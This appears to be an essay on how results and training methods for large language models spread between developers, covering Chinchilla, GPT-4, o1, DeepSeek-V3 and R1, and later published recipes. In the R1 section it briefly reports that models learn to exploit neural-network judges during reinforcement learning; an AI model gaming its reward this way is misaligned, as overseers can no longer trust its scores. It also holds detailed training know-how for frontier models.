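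The Chinese company DeepSeek checked the law by fitting new scaling laws to its own experiments for its first general language models, described in the DeepSeek LLM paper of January 2024. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, DeepSeek also found that parameters and tokens should grow at roughly the same rate, but that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower for higher-quality text. DeepSeek trained its 67-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, about 30 per parameter. It therefore learned mainly which experiment to run from the published work, and obtained its own numbers.

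Staff who left DeepMind also took knowledge of the method with them. Karen Simonyan, a co-author of the paper, co-founded Inflection AI in 2022. Arthur Mensch, a joint first author, co-founded Mistral AI in 2023 with two researchers who had worked on LLaMA at Meta. Even if DeepMind had kept the paper secret and forbidden them to take code or data, these founders would still have known roughly how much text to use for a model of a given size. Secrecy would have done more to hold back developers with no former DeepMind staff, such as DeepSeek.

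### Why developers now exceed the ratio

Many developers now train well beyond 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. This is consistent with the Chinchilla result. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that the 20-to-1 ratio minimises the loss for a fixed training budget, and that developers deliberately exceed it to get a small model that costs less to run.

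Under the corrected formula, a model half Chinchilla's size, with 35 billion parameters, would reach the same loss if its developer trained it on about 3.6 trillion tokens, or 104 per parameter. Training would take about 30 per cent more compute, but each token the model later processed or produced would take half as much. These savings would make up for the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion such tokens. A company with many millions of users could pass that number quickly, while a research group that runs a model only for its own experiments might never reach it.

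The rule of thumb was therefore directly useful only briefly, at least to companies with many customers. The method behind it stayed useful for longer, because a developer who wants to include running costs still needs a formula that relates loss to model size and the amount of training text.

### Whether the paper created more capable developers

Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues suggest that the Chinchilla paper "may have increased the number of actors capable of developing powerful language models". Their review of how AI laboratories should handle sensitive findings, *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, mentions this in a single clause, as one example of how much publication decisions can matter.

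The paper made such models cheaper. By the corrected formula, a model with about 40 billion parameters, trained on 800 billion tokens, would match GPT-3's loss with about 40 per cent less compute. Rethink Priorities estimated that OPT-175B's final training run cost $1.7 million, and the same saving would reduce that to about $1 million. Probably only a few organisations could afford the lower figure but not the higher one. The cost had already fallen much more between GPT-3 and OPT-175B, for reasons unrelated to the new ratio.

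The reduction in size may have mattered more than the saving in compute. A model with 40 billion parameters needs less than a quarter of GPT-3's memory, so engineers can spread it over their chips much more easily. This could have helped a small team that had money but little experience with very large models. But the team would have needed nearly three times as much text as OpenAI used for GPT-3, and Hoffmann and colleagues warned that more text would probably help only if it was of high quality.

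None of the known adopters clearly owed its ability to train large models to the paper. Meta had already trained OPT-175B, so Chinchilla only helped it build better models. Mistral's founders brought the knowledge with them. DeepSeek is the best candidate for a developer that the paper helped to create, but a company that could repeat the study could probably have trained a large model with a worse split between model size and data, at greater cost. Wasil and colleagues are most likely to be right about small groups, which may have relied on the ratio without leaving any record.

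The answer also depends on what counts as a powerful model. Any saving lets more developers build a model as good as GPT-3, but the paper probably changed little about who could compete with the best models of the day, since the leading laboratories could apply the same ratio to much larger budgets.

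## Results published without the method: GPT-4 and o1

Hoffmann and colleagues published Chinchilla's main settings and the experiments behind them. A year later, on 14 March 2023, OpenAI announced GPT-4 and published neither. In September 2024 it disclosed only a little more about o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. These two releases come closest to testing the effect of publishing a result without its method, because rivals received strong evidence that something worked but had to find most of the method elsewhere. The test is imperfect because rivals could use both models as products, and several had already made progress towards similar models through their staff or research programmes.

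### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* has only a few sentences on how OpenAI built the model. OpenAI trained GPT-4, a Transformer, to predict the next token using public and licensed data, then adjusted it with reinforcement learning based on people's judgements of its answers. OpenAI withheld the model's size, the hardware, the training compute, the make-up of the data and the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever told The Verge that week that competition was, for the time being, the more important reason.

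Most of the report was evidence that larger models were still getting better. GPT-4 answered 86.4 per cent of the MMLU exam questions correctly, while the best non-OpenAI language model tested the same way answered 70.7 per cent. On HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks, GPT-4 scored 67.0 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for Google's PaLM.

OpenAI also disclosed how well it had predicted these gains. Besides the final loss, its staff had forecast GPT-4's success on part of HumanEval, from training runs at least 1,000 times smaller, with the formula

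−E[log(pass rate)] = α × C^−k

Here C is compute, α and k are positive constants, the pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, and E is the average over problems. Suppose k is 0.2 and a small model solves a typical problem in 5 per cent of its attempts. The negative logarithm of 0.05 is about 3.0. Using a thousand times as much compute divides this by about 4, giving 0.75, which corresponds to a pass rate of 47 per cent.

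OpenAI's staff set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the others into six groups by difficulty and recorded their forecasts before training ended. They plotted the results for one group, where the forecast was very accurate, and wrote that the forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. These results give some support to the step that nost had disputed in 2021, from a lower loss to useful abilities. Before paying for the full training run, a company could apparently estimate how well a model would write simple programs. The evidence covers only one kind of task, though, and OpenAI acknowledged that some other abilities remained hard to predict.

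OpenAI scaled the compute axis of these curves so that GPT-4's total equals one, and it gave no values for α or k. A rival could see that progress was smooth but not how much compute it would need to reach any point on the curves.

### The first models to match GPT-4

Google's PaLM 2 and Anthropic's Claude 2, released in May and July 2023, each scored about 78 per cent on MMLU. The table lists the first models whose developers reported scores close to GPT-4's original ones.

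| Model | Announced | Months after GPT-4 | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | – | 86.4% | 67.0% |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | 6 December 2023 | 9 | 83.7% | 74.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 4 March 2024 | 12 | 86.8% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 23 July 2024 | 16 | 87.3% | 89.0% |

Google advertised an MMLU score of 90.0 per cent for Gemini Ultra, but obtained it by drawing 32 reasoned answers to each question. Under the simpler conditions OpenAI had used, Gemini Ultra scored below GPT-4, and the public could not try it until February 2024. The first closed rival therefore arrived nine or twelve months after GPT-4, depending on how strictly one judges. Meta's model, the first of this quality whose weights outsiders could download, followed 16 months after GPT-4.

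OpenAI kept improving GPT-4, so matching its March 2023 scores was easier than catching up with the company. In Meta's report, the January 2024 version scored 86.6 per cent on HumanEval. The problems in both tests had also been public for years, so some may have been in the newer models' training data.

All three companies were already convinced that scaling worked. Google had trained PaLM with about eight times GPT-3's compute, and Meta had built OPT-175B and LLaMA. Anthropic's founders included Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had worked on GPT-3 and the first scaling laws at OpenAI. They left too early to know GPT-4's settings, but they knew how to organise a project of that kind. GPT-4 may have led the three companies to raise their budgets and ambitions, but the case mainly tests whether withholding a method holds back rivals who are already convinced. These rivals caught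 up in 9 to 16 months without the method, and nobody knows how much sooner they would have done so with it.

OpenAI did not keep everything secret either. In July 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published what it claimed were GPT-4's size, architecture and training data. OpenAI did not confirm the figures, but if they were roughly right, rivals knew the outline of OpenAI's method four months after the announcement. They may also have heard about the model much earlier, since OpenAI had finished training it by August 2022 and was showing its progress to Bill Gates the next month. ChatGPT further complicates the case, because it ran on an older model and Gwern credits it with the shock that spurred Google.

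### The two plots in the o1 announcement

The o1 announcement is a better test of whether a result published without its method convinces people, because it concerned a use of compute that no rival had yet shown to work on a large scale. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* that it had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to make more productive use of its chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a language model writes out before its final answer. For example, o1 learned to notice mistakes and try another approach.

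The main evidence was two plots of o1's accuracy on AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, with one attempt per problem. Accuracy rises with the compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning in the left plot, and with the compute o1 uses while answering in the right plot. The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples of compute. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, describes the growth in the left plot as more or less linear and the gains in the right plot as similar or larger.

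A straight line on such a plot means that each doubling of compute adds about the same number of percentage points. If eight times the compute raised accuracy from 40 to 55 per cent, for instance, reaching 70 per cent would take another eightfold increase, to 64 times the original amount. The line must flatten eventually, because accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent. These plots related compute directly to the share of hard problems a model could solve, whereas Kaplan's curves had shown a slow fall in loss, and the practical value of that was uncertain.

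As with GPT-4, OpenAI put no figures on the compute axes, but it did give some results that indicate how much compute a better answer takes. o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems with a single attempt at each, 83 per cent when OpenAI took a consensus of 64 attempts, and 93 per cent when a trained scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. The 64 attempts therefore took about 64 times the compute and added nine percentage points. GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous model, had averaged 12 per cent.

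OpenAI did not describe the learning algorithm, the training problems or the size of the model. ARC Prize, which runs a series of reasoning benchmarks, noted that it was unclear how OpenAI selected the chains of thought it trained on. OpenAI also decided to show users only a summary of the model's reasoning, and listed competitive advantage among its reasons.

Still, OpenAI published several complete chains of thought as examples, along with posts about the models and a report on safety tests. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* describes this as a substantial amount of information. The most useful hint may have been the phrase "reinforcement learning". Other researchers were trying to improve reasoning by scoring each step separately or by searching through many possible continuations, somewhat as a chess program searches through moves. If rivals believed OpenAI, they could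 give these approaches a lower priority.

### DeepSeek's preview and R1

In September OpenAI released only an early version, o1-preview, which solved 44.6 per cent of the AIME problems. Ten weeks later, on 20 November, DeepSeek (2024) put DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview online and claimed that it matched o1-preview on AIME and on MATH, another set of competition problems. One user who tried it also found the two equal at high-school competition mathematics, according to their comment on the forum post *DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview was announced today*. DeepSeek's model was weaker than o1-preview on graduate-level science, programming and logic puzzles, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Reasoning Revealed*.

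DeepSeek let users read the model's reasoning as it appeared. It also published its own version of OpenAI's right-hand plot, with units, ten weeks after OpenAI had published the original without them. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, accuracy on AIME rose from 21 per cent when the model used fewer than 1,000 tokens to 66.7 per cent when it used more than 100,000, an average gain of at most seven percentage points per doubling.

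DeepSeek released the full R1 model and its weights on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after the o1 announcement. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported a score of 79.8 per cent on AIME, slightly above OpenAI's December version of o1. R1 scored slightly lower than o1 on tests of general knowledge. On the same day, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced Kimi k1.5 and reported a score of 77.5 per cent on AIME. *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a lecture from RLHF Book, describes R1 as "a surprisingly fast o1 replication".

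### Announcement, earlier research or model outputs

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had posted a version of Wiener's remark about the atomic bomb a few weeks before R1 came out. International Intrigue quotes the post, in which he wrote that it is "(relatively) easy to copy something" that one knows works and contrasted this with trying something new and risky. He didn't name a company, and he had an obvious interest in presenting his competitors as imitators.

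The rivals' accounts partly support him. Guo and colleagues credit o1 as the first model to improve reasoning by lengthening the chain of thought, and they say earlier published attempts fell short of it. They aimed to match o1. But they also cite DeepSeek's own experiments with reinforcement learning for mathematics from 2023 and early 2024. They trained R1 with an algorithm from a paper DeepSeek released in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1.

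Mark Chen, who helped lead OpenAI's research, wrote on X after R1's release that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. The concession is good evidence against simple copying, since OpenAI gained little by making it. Chen didn't claim that DeepSeek would have looked for those ideas at the same time, or spent as much on them, if OpenAI had kept o1 secret.

Flood Sung, a researcher at Moonshot, addressed this point more directly in a post about Kimi k1.5 on the Chinese site Zhihu. He recalled that a Moonshot founder had found more than a year earlier that long chains of thought helped small models with arithmetic. The company had not pursued the idea because long outputs were expensive, but returned to it after o1. Geoffrey Irving said GPT-3 had given DeepMind a similar organisational push four years earlier. Each account is one participant's recollection, but both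 describe the same mechanism.

OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek may have copied its work. Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work* reports that OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had proof of distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, repeated the accusation on television without describing the evidence, according to Fortune (2025). A few days before OpenAI's statement, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had argued that DeepSeek had built new ideas on top of other people's published work.

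Distilling o1 itself would have been difficult because OpenAI hid its raw reasoning and showed only answers and summaries. Outputs of OpenAI's older models, however, were widely available. In a later version of the R1 paper, Guo and colleagues acknowledged that the web pages used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model they developed into R1, included many answers written by OpenAI's models. They denied intentionally including synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase of that training.

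Outside researchers found this fairly convincing. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face told Scientific American, in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, that he couldn't be certain R1 had not learned from OpenAI's outputs, but that attempts at replication suggested DeepSeek's method was good enough without them. The replications are evidence that a laboratory could have built a model like R1 from the recipe alone, but they can't establish whether DeepSeek did so in 2024.

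Former OpenAI staff are a less likely explanation for DeepSeek than for Anthropic. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that nobody on the team behind an earlier model had returned from abroad. Informal contacts remain possible, but DeepSeek has no known equivalent of the GPT-3 paper's co-authors who founded Anthropic.

### What can be inferred from the intervals

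The intervals indicate how quickly a prepared laboratory can follow once it knows that something works. DeepSeek matched o1 within about four months without OpenAI's full method. Its earlier preview suggests that it had already done much of the groundwork, since ten weeks is very little time to choose an algorithm, collect problems, train a model and open it to the public.

The intervals do not measure how much each announcement sped up rivals' work. R1 appeared four months after the o1 announcement, which may have saved DeepSeek only a few weeks if it was already about to finish a similar model, or a year or more if it had the skills but no plan to use them on this scale. A long interval is equally ambiguous, because a rival that takes 16 months may have started from nothing or may have been slowed by a lack of chips.

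The start of the interval is also uncertain. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had a project called Q* that could solve school-level mathematics problems, and that some staff thought it might be a breakthrough. A rival that took the report seriously had ten months' warning of o1. In August 2024, researchers at Berkeley and Google DeepMind published a study in which extra compute at answer time sometimes helped more than a larger model, so at least some people outside OpenAI were already working on half of the idea behind o1.

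Whether others would soon have found the rest depends on why nobody had done it earlier. A forum post, *Here’s something that confuses me about o1/o3*, asks why no competitor tried reinforcement learning on chains of thought at a decent scale, even though people had often discussed it in 2022 and 2023. If nobody believed it would be worthwhile, the o1 announcement could have saved rivals a lot of time. The lecture from RLHF Book says instead that such training only became viable with the base models available from about 2024. If so, several laboratories would probably have reached the same result at about the same time without any announcement.

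An experiment at DeepSeek gives the second explanation some support. When Guo and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to a smaller model with 32 billion parameters, it did worse than the same model trained on R1's outputs. They concluded that the reasoning patterns found by larger models were crucial. This suggests that the method depends on a strong starting model, but not that models first became strong enough in 2024. Both explanations could also be true, since a laboratory might have needed a better model and a reason to spend money on it.

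Across the three OpenAI releases, the delay before a comparable model with downloadable weights fell from 23 months after GPT-3 to 16 after GPT-4 and four after o1. The delays shortened even though OpenAI had published GPT-3's architecture and main training settings but not those of the later models. Rivals may not have needed the method, but other changes could also explain the shorter delays, even if publishing it would have shortened them further. Training GPT-3 or GPT-4 meant paying for a huge new run, while Guo and colleagues describe the further training that improves reasoning as cheap compared with the initial training. DeepSeek had released the model underlying R1 only the month before R1. By 2024, more companies also had enough chips and experienced staff to compete.

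### How publication rules changed

OpenAI anticipated some of this secrecy in its charter of April 2018. The company committed to publishing most of its AI research at that time, but expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing and make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. The charter didn't distinguish between the results of capability research and the methods. It also didn't cite competition as a reason for secrecy, though the GPT-4 report did five years later. In practice, OpenAI came to publish test scores and compute curves but not the methods behind them.

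Google DeepMind had commercial reasons to restrict both methods and results. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025, based on interviews with seven current and former research scientists, that the company had tightened its internal review and held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. One of the scientists could not imagine the company publishing the Transformer paper for general use today. The newspaper also described resistance to papers that might make Google's Gemini models look worse than competitors' models. Such a paper can be unwelcome because of its result even if it doesn't help a rival's engineers. Google DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year. Six months is longer than the time between o1 and R1, so in a fast-moving area the delay could keep a method private for the whole period in which rivals would gain most from it.

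By 2026 OpenAI was arguing that companies had a duty to publish some results. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), released on 6 September, described how far the company's own AI agents had taken over AI research. For every day a person in its research organisation worked, agents did the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, called this an unusually detailed picture of automated research inside a leading company.

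OpenAI wanted to encourage a norm of such disclosure and proposed that governments require companies to track their progress publicly. It explained how it made its measurements so that others could compare theirs, but promised further openness only as far as security and proprietary information allowed. The post contains no training settings for the agents. An outsider could learn from it that automation was helping OpenAI and that the company aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but not how to build one.

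By Wiener's reasoning, this is the more dangerous half to publish, since it shows every competitor where to invest. OpenAI defended publishing it by arguing that the public can't govern a technology without knowing how it is developing. The figures may also persuade rivals less than o1's plots did. Most of them measure how much OpenAI's researchers use the agents, and the company warned that such measures are hard to relate to research progress. Researchers were running more experiments, but they also had much more compute than in 2025. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had required someone to step in at least once.

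## Published training recipes, from Megatron-LM to DeepSeek

OpenAI published the results of GPT-4 and o1 but left competitors to work out the methods. In December 2024 DeepSeek, by contrast, released both DeepSeek-V3, the model it soon developed into R1, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes in detail how DeepSeek built the model. By then few developers needed persuading that scaling works, so nearly everything useful in the report concerns how to scale.

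### The DeepSeek-V3 recipe

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion for each token. In 58 of the model's 61 layers, DeepSeek replaced one large block of parameters with 257 smaller ones, called experts. One expert processes every token, and a scoring function picks eight of the other 256. With N as the 37 billion parameters in use and D as the 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula C ≈ 6ND gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, or ten times that of GPT-3. Using all 671 billion parameters for every token would have taken about 18 times as much compute.

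Without correction, the scoring function tends to favour a few experts, which overloads some chips and leaves others idle. Developers usually counter this by adding a penalty for imbalance to the loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek relies mainly on an adjustable number, b, for each expert. The model picks the eight experts with the highest s + b, where s is the expert's score for the token. After each training step, the software lowers b by 0.001 for every overloaded expert and raises it by 0.001 for every underloaded one. The weights on the chosen experts' outputs still depend only on s.

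Another change saves memory when the model is in use. A Transformer stores numbers about each token to use when processing later ones. For a model of V3's shape, the standard design would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer, which DeepSeek compresses to 576.

The recipe also covers the format of the numbers. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. But 8 bits cover a narrow range, and a single unusually large value can reduce the precision of all the numbers that share its scale. DeepSeek therefore gave each small group of numbers, such as every 128 intermediate results, its own scale. It also found that its chips kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up products, which caused errors of up to nearly 2 per cent in a test. To avoid this, it moved the partial sums to more precise circuits after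 every 128 products. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of the loss with 16-bit numbers.

DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 graphics processors (GPUs), which were designed to comply with the US export controls of 2022. The GPUs sit in groups of eight, and connections within a group are about three times as fast as those between groups. Because the experts are spread over many GPUs, tokens constantly move between them, and this communication would have taken about as long as the computation. To limit the delay, DeepSeek restricted each token to experts in at most four groups and devised a schedule called DualPipe, in which the GPUs compute on one portion of the data while exchanging another.

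The training schedule is specific enough to copy. The learning rate rises to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 2,000 steps, stays there until the model has processed 10 trillion tokens, and then falls to a tenth of that over the next 4.3 trillion. The batch grows from about 13 million tokens to 63 million. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated the best batch size for their largest models at one to two million tokens.

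DeepSeek was much vaguer about the data. Compared with its previous model, it used a larger share of mathematics and code, covered more languages and removed more repetition, but it did not list its sources or their proportions. A competitor that copied everything else would still have had to collect and filter trillions of tokens of its own.

### What the reported cost leaves out

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
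|---|---|---|
| Main training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer passages | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later fine-tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The main training took about 54 days. The total cost is an assumed rental price per GPU-hour multiplied by the GPU-hours of the final run, though it became famous as the price of a leading AI model. DeepSeek said this figure excluded earlier research and trial experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries. The fine-tuning used answers generated by an early version of R1, and the 5,000 GPU-hours listed for fine-tuning presumably don't cover developing that model.

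DeepSeek had far more hardware than this one run needed. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) says the company operated Asia's first cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, and suggests that computing power acquired before the export controls may have contributed to its efficiency. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 newer chips. He puts their cost at about $1 billion and concludes that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of American AI laboratories.

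A competitor with $6 million and a copy of the report therefore could not have counted on reproducing the model. But a recipe lets the reader skip at least some of the excluded research.

### What a competitor could not have inferred

Anyone who knew that scaling works could have guessed that DeepSeek-V3 would need more compute and text than its predecessor, and the mixture-of-experts design was already public. But an engineer could not have learned from a scaling curve that an H800 loses precision when it adds 8-bit products, or that 128 products is a good point at which to move the sum elsewhere. The engineer would have had to build the system and find out why it failed, or read about these details.

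The experiments in the report give an idea of how much compute readers can save by using its published results. In one, DeepSeek trained two models with 229 billion parameters on 540 billion tokens each, to test whether training a model to predict the token after next, as well as the next one, improves it. The change raised the score on HumanEval, the programming test, from 44.5 to 53.7 per cent but slightly lowered the score on MMLU. In another, DeepSeek compared its method of balancing the experts with the usual penalty, using two models of the same size trained on 578 billion tokens each. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, these four training runs took about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly as much as training GPT-3.

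Written recipes leave out some of the knowledge, though, as Microsoft found when it tried to train BERT-Large from Google's published design. DeepSeek's report is more detailed, and the company released the code for DualPipe and several other components in early 2025. Even so, a team with different chips or a different network would have had to redo much of the tuning.

### Megatron-LM and Meta's logbook

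Engineers had been sharing this kind of help for years. In September 2019, eight months before the GPT-3 paper, Nvidia released Megatron-LM, the software it had used to train a language model with 8 billion parameters. The software splits a model across many GPUs. Neither of OpenAI's 2020 papers explained how to do this. In 2021, Nvidia's researchers and others published an improved version, along with a paper on how to train much larger models efficiently.

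Cottier found that Megatron-LM made up a significant part of the code for Meta's OPT-175B, AI21's Jurassic-1-Jumbo, BLOOM and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, as well as for Megatron-Turing NLG, which Nvidia helped to build. Google and DeepMind used other tools. The software helped companies with money and professional engineers, such as Meta and AI21, as well as amateurs. A graduate student who had replicated GPT-2 told Shevlane that with Megatron's code and enough money, a high-school student could do it. Sid Black of EleutherAI found Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, a similar tool from Microsoft, frustrating and slow to extend, but he was glad to have them.

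*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) presented Meta's copy of GPT-3 in May 2022. Meta also made a different kind of disclosure by releasing the logbook in which the team had recorded its infrastructure problems. Research papers normally describe only the run that worked, so a logbook that also shows what broke is more useful to a team about to try the same thing. According to Cottier, Meta finished the model 78 days after starting the project, and training took only 33 of those days.

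It is hard to trace who used the logbook, because a team that avoids a known fault has nothing to report. Use of the code is easier to trace. Cottier could not say how much time Megatron-LM had saved, but he expected it had significantly reduced the expertise needed to start a project on GPT-3's scale. He called the wider process a "diffusion cascade", in which published software, datasets, smaller models and details of method gradually fill the gaps the first developer left.

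### R1's method and the first replications

The R1 paper of January 2025 was both a striking result and a fairly simple method. *DeepSeek-R1* describes an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes 16 answers to each question, and a program rewards each one, mainly by checking the final result or by running the model's code on test cases. The algorithm then compares each answer's reward, r, with the rewards of the whole group:

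advantage = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with limits on how much a single update can change the model. The older standard method needs a second network, typically as large as the model, to estimate how good an answer is.

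When DeepSeek applied this procedure directly to the base version of V3, accuracy on the AIME mathematics exam rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The paper also reports that DeepSeek did not use neural networks to judge the reasoning tasks, because it had found that a model learns to exploit such judges during large-scale training. This warning could spare a competitor the expense of trying the same approach.

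DeepSeek's published recipe for R1 was incomplete at first. In *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a survey of the replications, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) note that DeepSeek had withheld its training data and the settings for the main stages. A later version of the R1 paper gives many of the settings, such as the learning rate and the number of steps, but by then other groups had worked out their own. DeepSeek never released the roughly 800,000 examples it used for fine-tuning.

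Within weeks, several groups published substitutes for that data. Hugging Face's Open-R1 project assembled 220,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions, the OpenThoughts project assembled 114,000 examples from several fields, and the start-up Bespoke Labs assembled about 17,000. The groups used these sets to teach smaller models to reason. DeepSeek's own 32-billion-parameter model of this kind had scored 72.6 per cent on AIME, and Light-R1, from the Chinese company Qihoo 360, reached 73.0 per cent with about a tenth as many examples. Some of these scores may be inflated, because few of the groups reported removing test questions from their training data.

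Most of these projects used R1 itself as well as the recipe. R1, which anyone could download and run, generated the worked solutions in Open-R1, OpenThoughts, Bespoke Labs' set and Light-R1. These projects are therefore better evidence for the effect of releasing a model than for the effect of describing a method. Other groups reran the reinforcement learning, usually using GRPO or the older algorithm with small changes. Their work tests the recipe itself, and the survey treats their results as comparable to DeepSeek's for similar training procedures.

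### Later recipes, from Meta to Arcee

OpenAI's plots for o1 had shown that more reinforcement learning gives better results, but without units or a method. A study from Meta, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), supplied both in October 2025. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to a model's success rate during training:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

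R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used so far, M is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20 per cent with a ceiling of 60 per cent, and B is 1. It reaches 40 per cent at M, 52 per cent with four times as much compute and about 58 per cent with 16 times as much. A laboratory can fit the curve to the early part of a run and stop the run if the ceiling looks too low.

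The study took more than 400,000 GPU hours, about a seventh of the total for DeepSeek-V3, though on faster chips. Meta used the results to choose a combination of methods it called ScaleRL. In a single run of 100,000 GPU hours, the final performance closely matched the forecast made from its early stages.

Meta invented none of the ingredients of ScaleRL. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), ScaleRL builds on DeepSeek's GRPO and adopts another technique from the Chinese company MiniMax. In the *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University cite Meta's study and examine how best to divide the compute that goes into generating answers during training. They also thank Rishabh Agarwal, one of the Meta study's co-authors, for his comments, so they may have learned as much from conversation as from the paper.

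The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research organisation, has made the most complete disclosure. For *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, it released the training data, the code, and both the intermediate and final versions of the models. Researchers can trace a step in a model's reasoning back to its training data, which they can't do with DeepSeek's models. Ai2 says its 32-billion-parameter base model is better than any other equally open one. That model is about a twentieth of the size of DeepSeek-V3, so it is probably more useful to academics than to a company trying to compete with the largest models.

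The V3 recipe had become close to an industry standard. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a Chinese-language survey from August, describes a design shared by DeepSeek-V3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, with many small experts, a method of balancing them, and communication that overlaps with computation. K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32.6 billion of them for each token. Moonshot acknowledged that its architecture is similar to DeepSeek-V3's, which is much better evidence of influence than resemblance alone. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) starts from DeepSeek's description of how it runs its models to work out how Huawei, a chip maker, could run them on its own hardware.

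American companies also learned from Chinese recipes. In February 2026 Arcee, a small US company, published the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, which describes how it trained a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters. Arcee used Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan and others released in 2024, and the report cites both Muon's public code and the K2 paper. A start-up that had to develop its own optimiser and architecture could hardly have attempted a model of this size.

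### Who gains from a recipe

Arcee, Moonshot, AI21 and, in 2022, Meta already believed that large models were worth building and could pay for the chips, but they had less experience than the leaders. A researcher who had trained large models told Cottier that a developer needs enough compute for several attempts, "since the first try will probably not work", as well as specialists in distributed training and people who can find out what is going wrong. A good recipe reduces the number of failed attempts and makes up for some of the missing specialists.

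A published recipe helps a group much less if it doesn't have enough chips, as EleutherAI found. Cottier estimated that compute makes up about 87 per cent of what such a model costs in compute and salaries, with a 90 per cent interval of 64 to 98 per cent. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also named the embargo on advanced chips as his company's main constraint, according to RAND.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. This gap depends on more than how fast recipes spread. Open developers also learn from the results of closed models alone, hire experienced staff and train on the outputs of other companies' models. The gap also depends on their access to chips and on when companies release their models, since a closed company may keep its best one to itself for months. It could therefore grow or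 shrink without any change in what developers publish about their methods.

### Whether methods are now the valuable secret

Once every serious developer believes in scaling, another demonstration that it works is worth little to them, but a cheaper way to scale becomes more valuable as budgets grow. Amodei wrote that every leading company regularly finds compute multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes one of about 2, and once in a while one of about 10.

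Eight multipliers of 1.2 together reduce the compute needed by a factor of 4.3 if their effects are independent. Just one would save about $167 million on a training run that would otherwise cost $1 billion. Amodei also argued that companies spend the savings on better models rather than keeping them. If so, publishing a multiplier speeds up the richest developers as well as those trying to catch up.

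DeepSeek-V3 suggests how large the combined effect can be. In DeepSeek's own tests, the base model beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks. Meta's model uses 11 times as many parameters per token and was trained on about the same amount of text. Some of the difference may come from better training data, which DeepSeek did not disclose.

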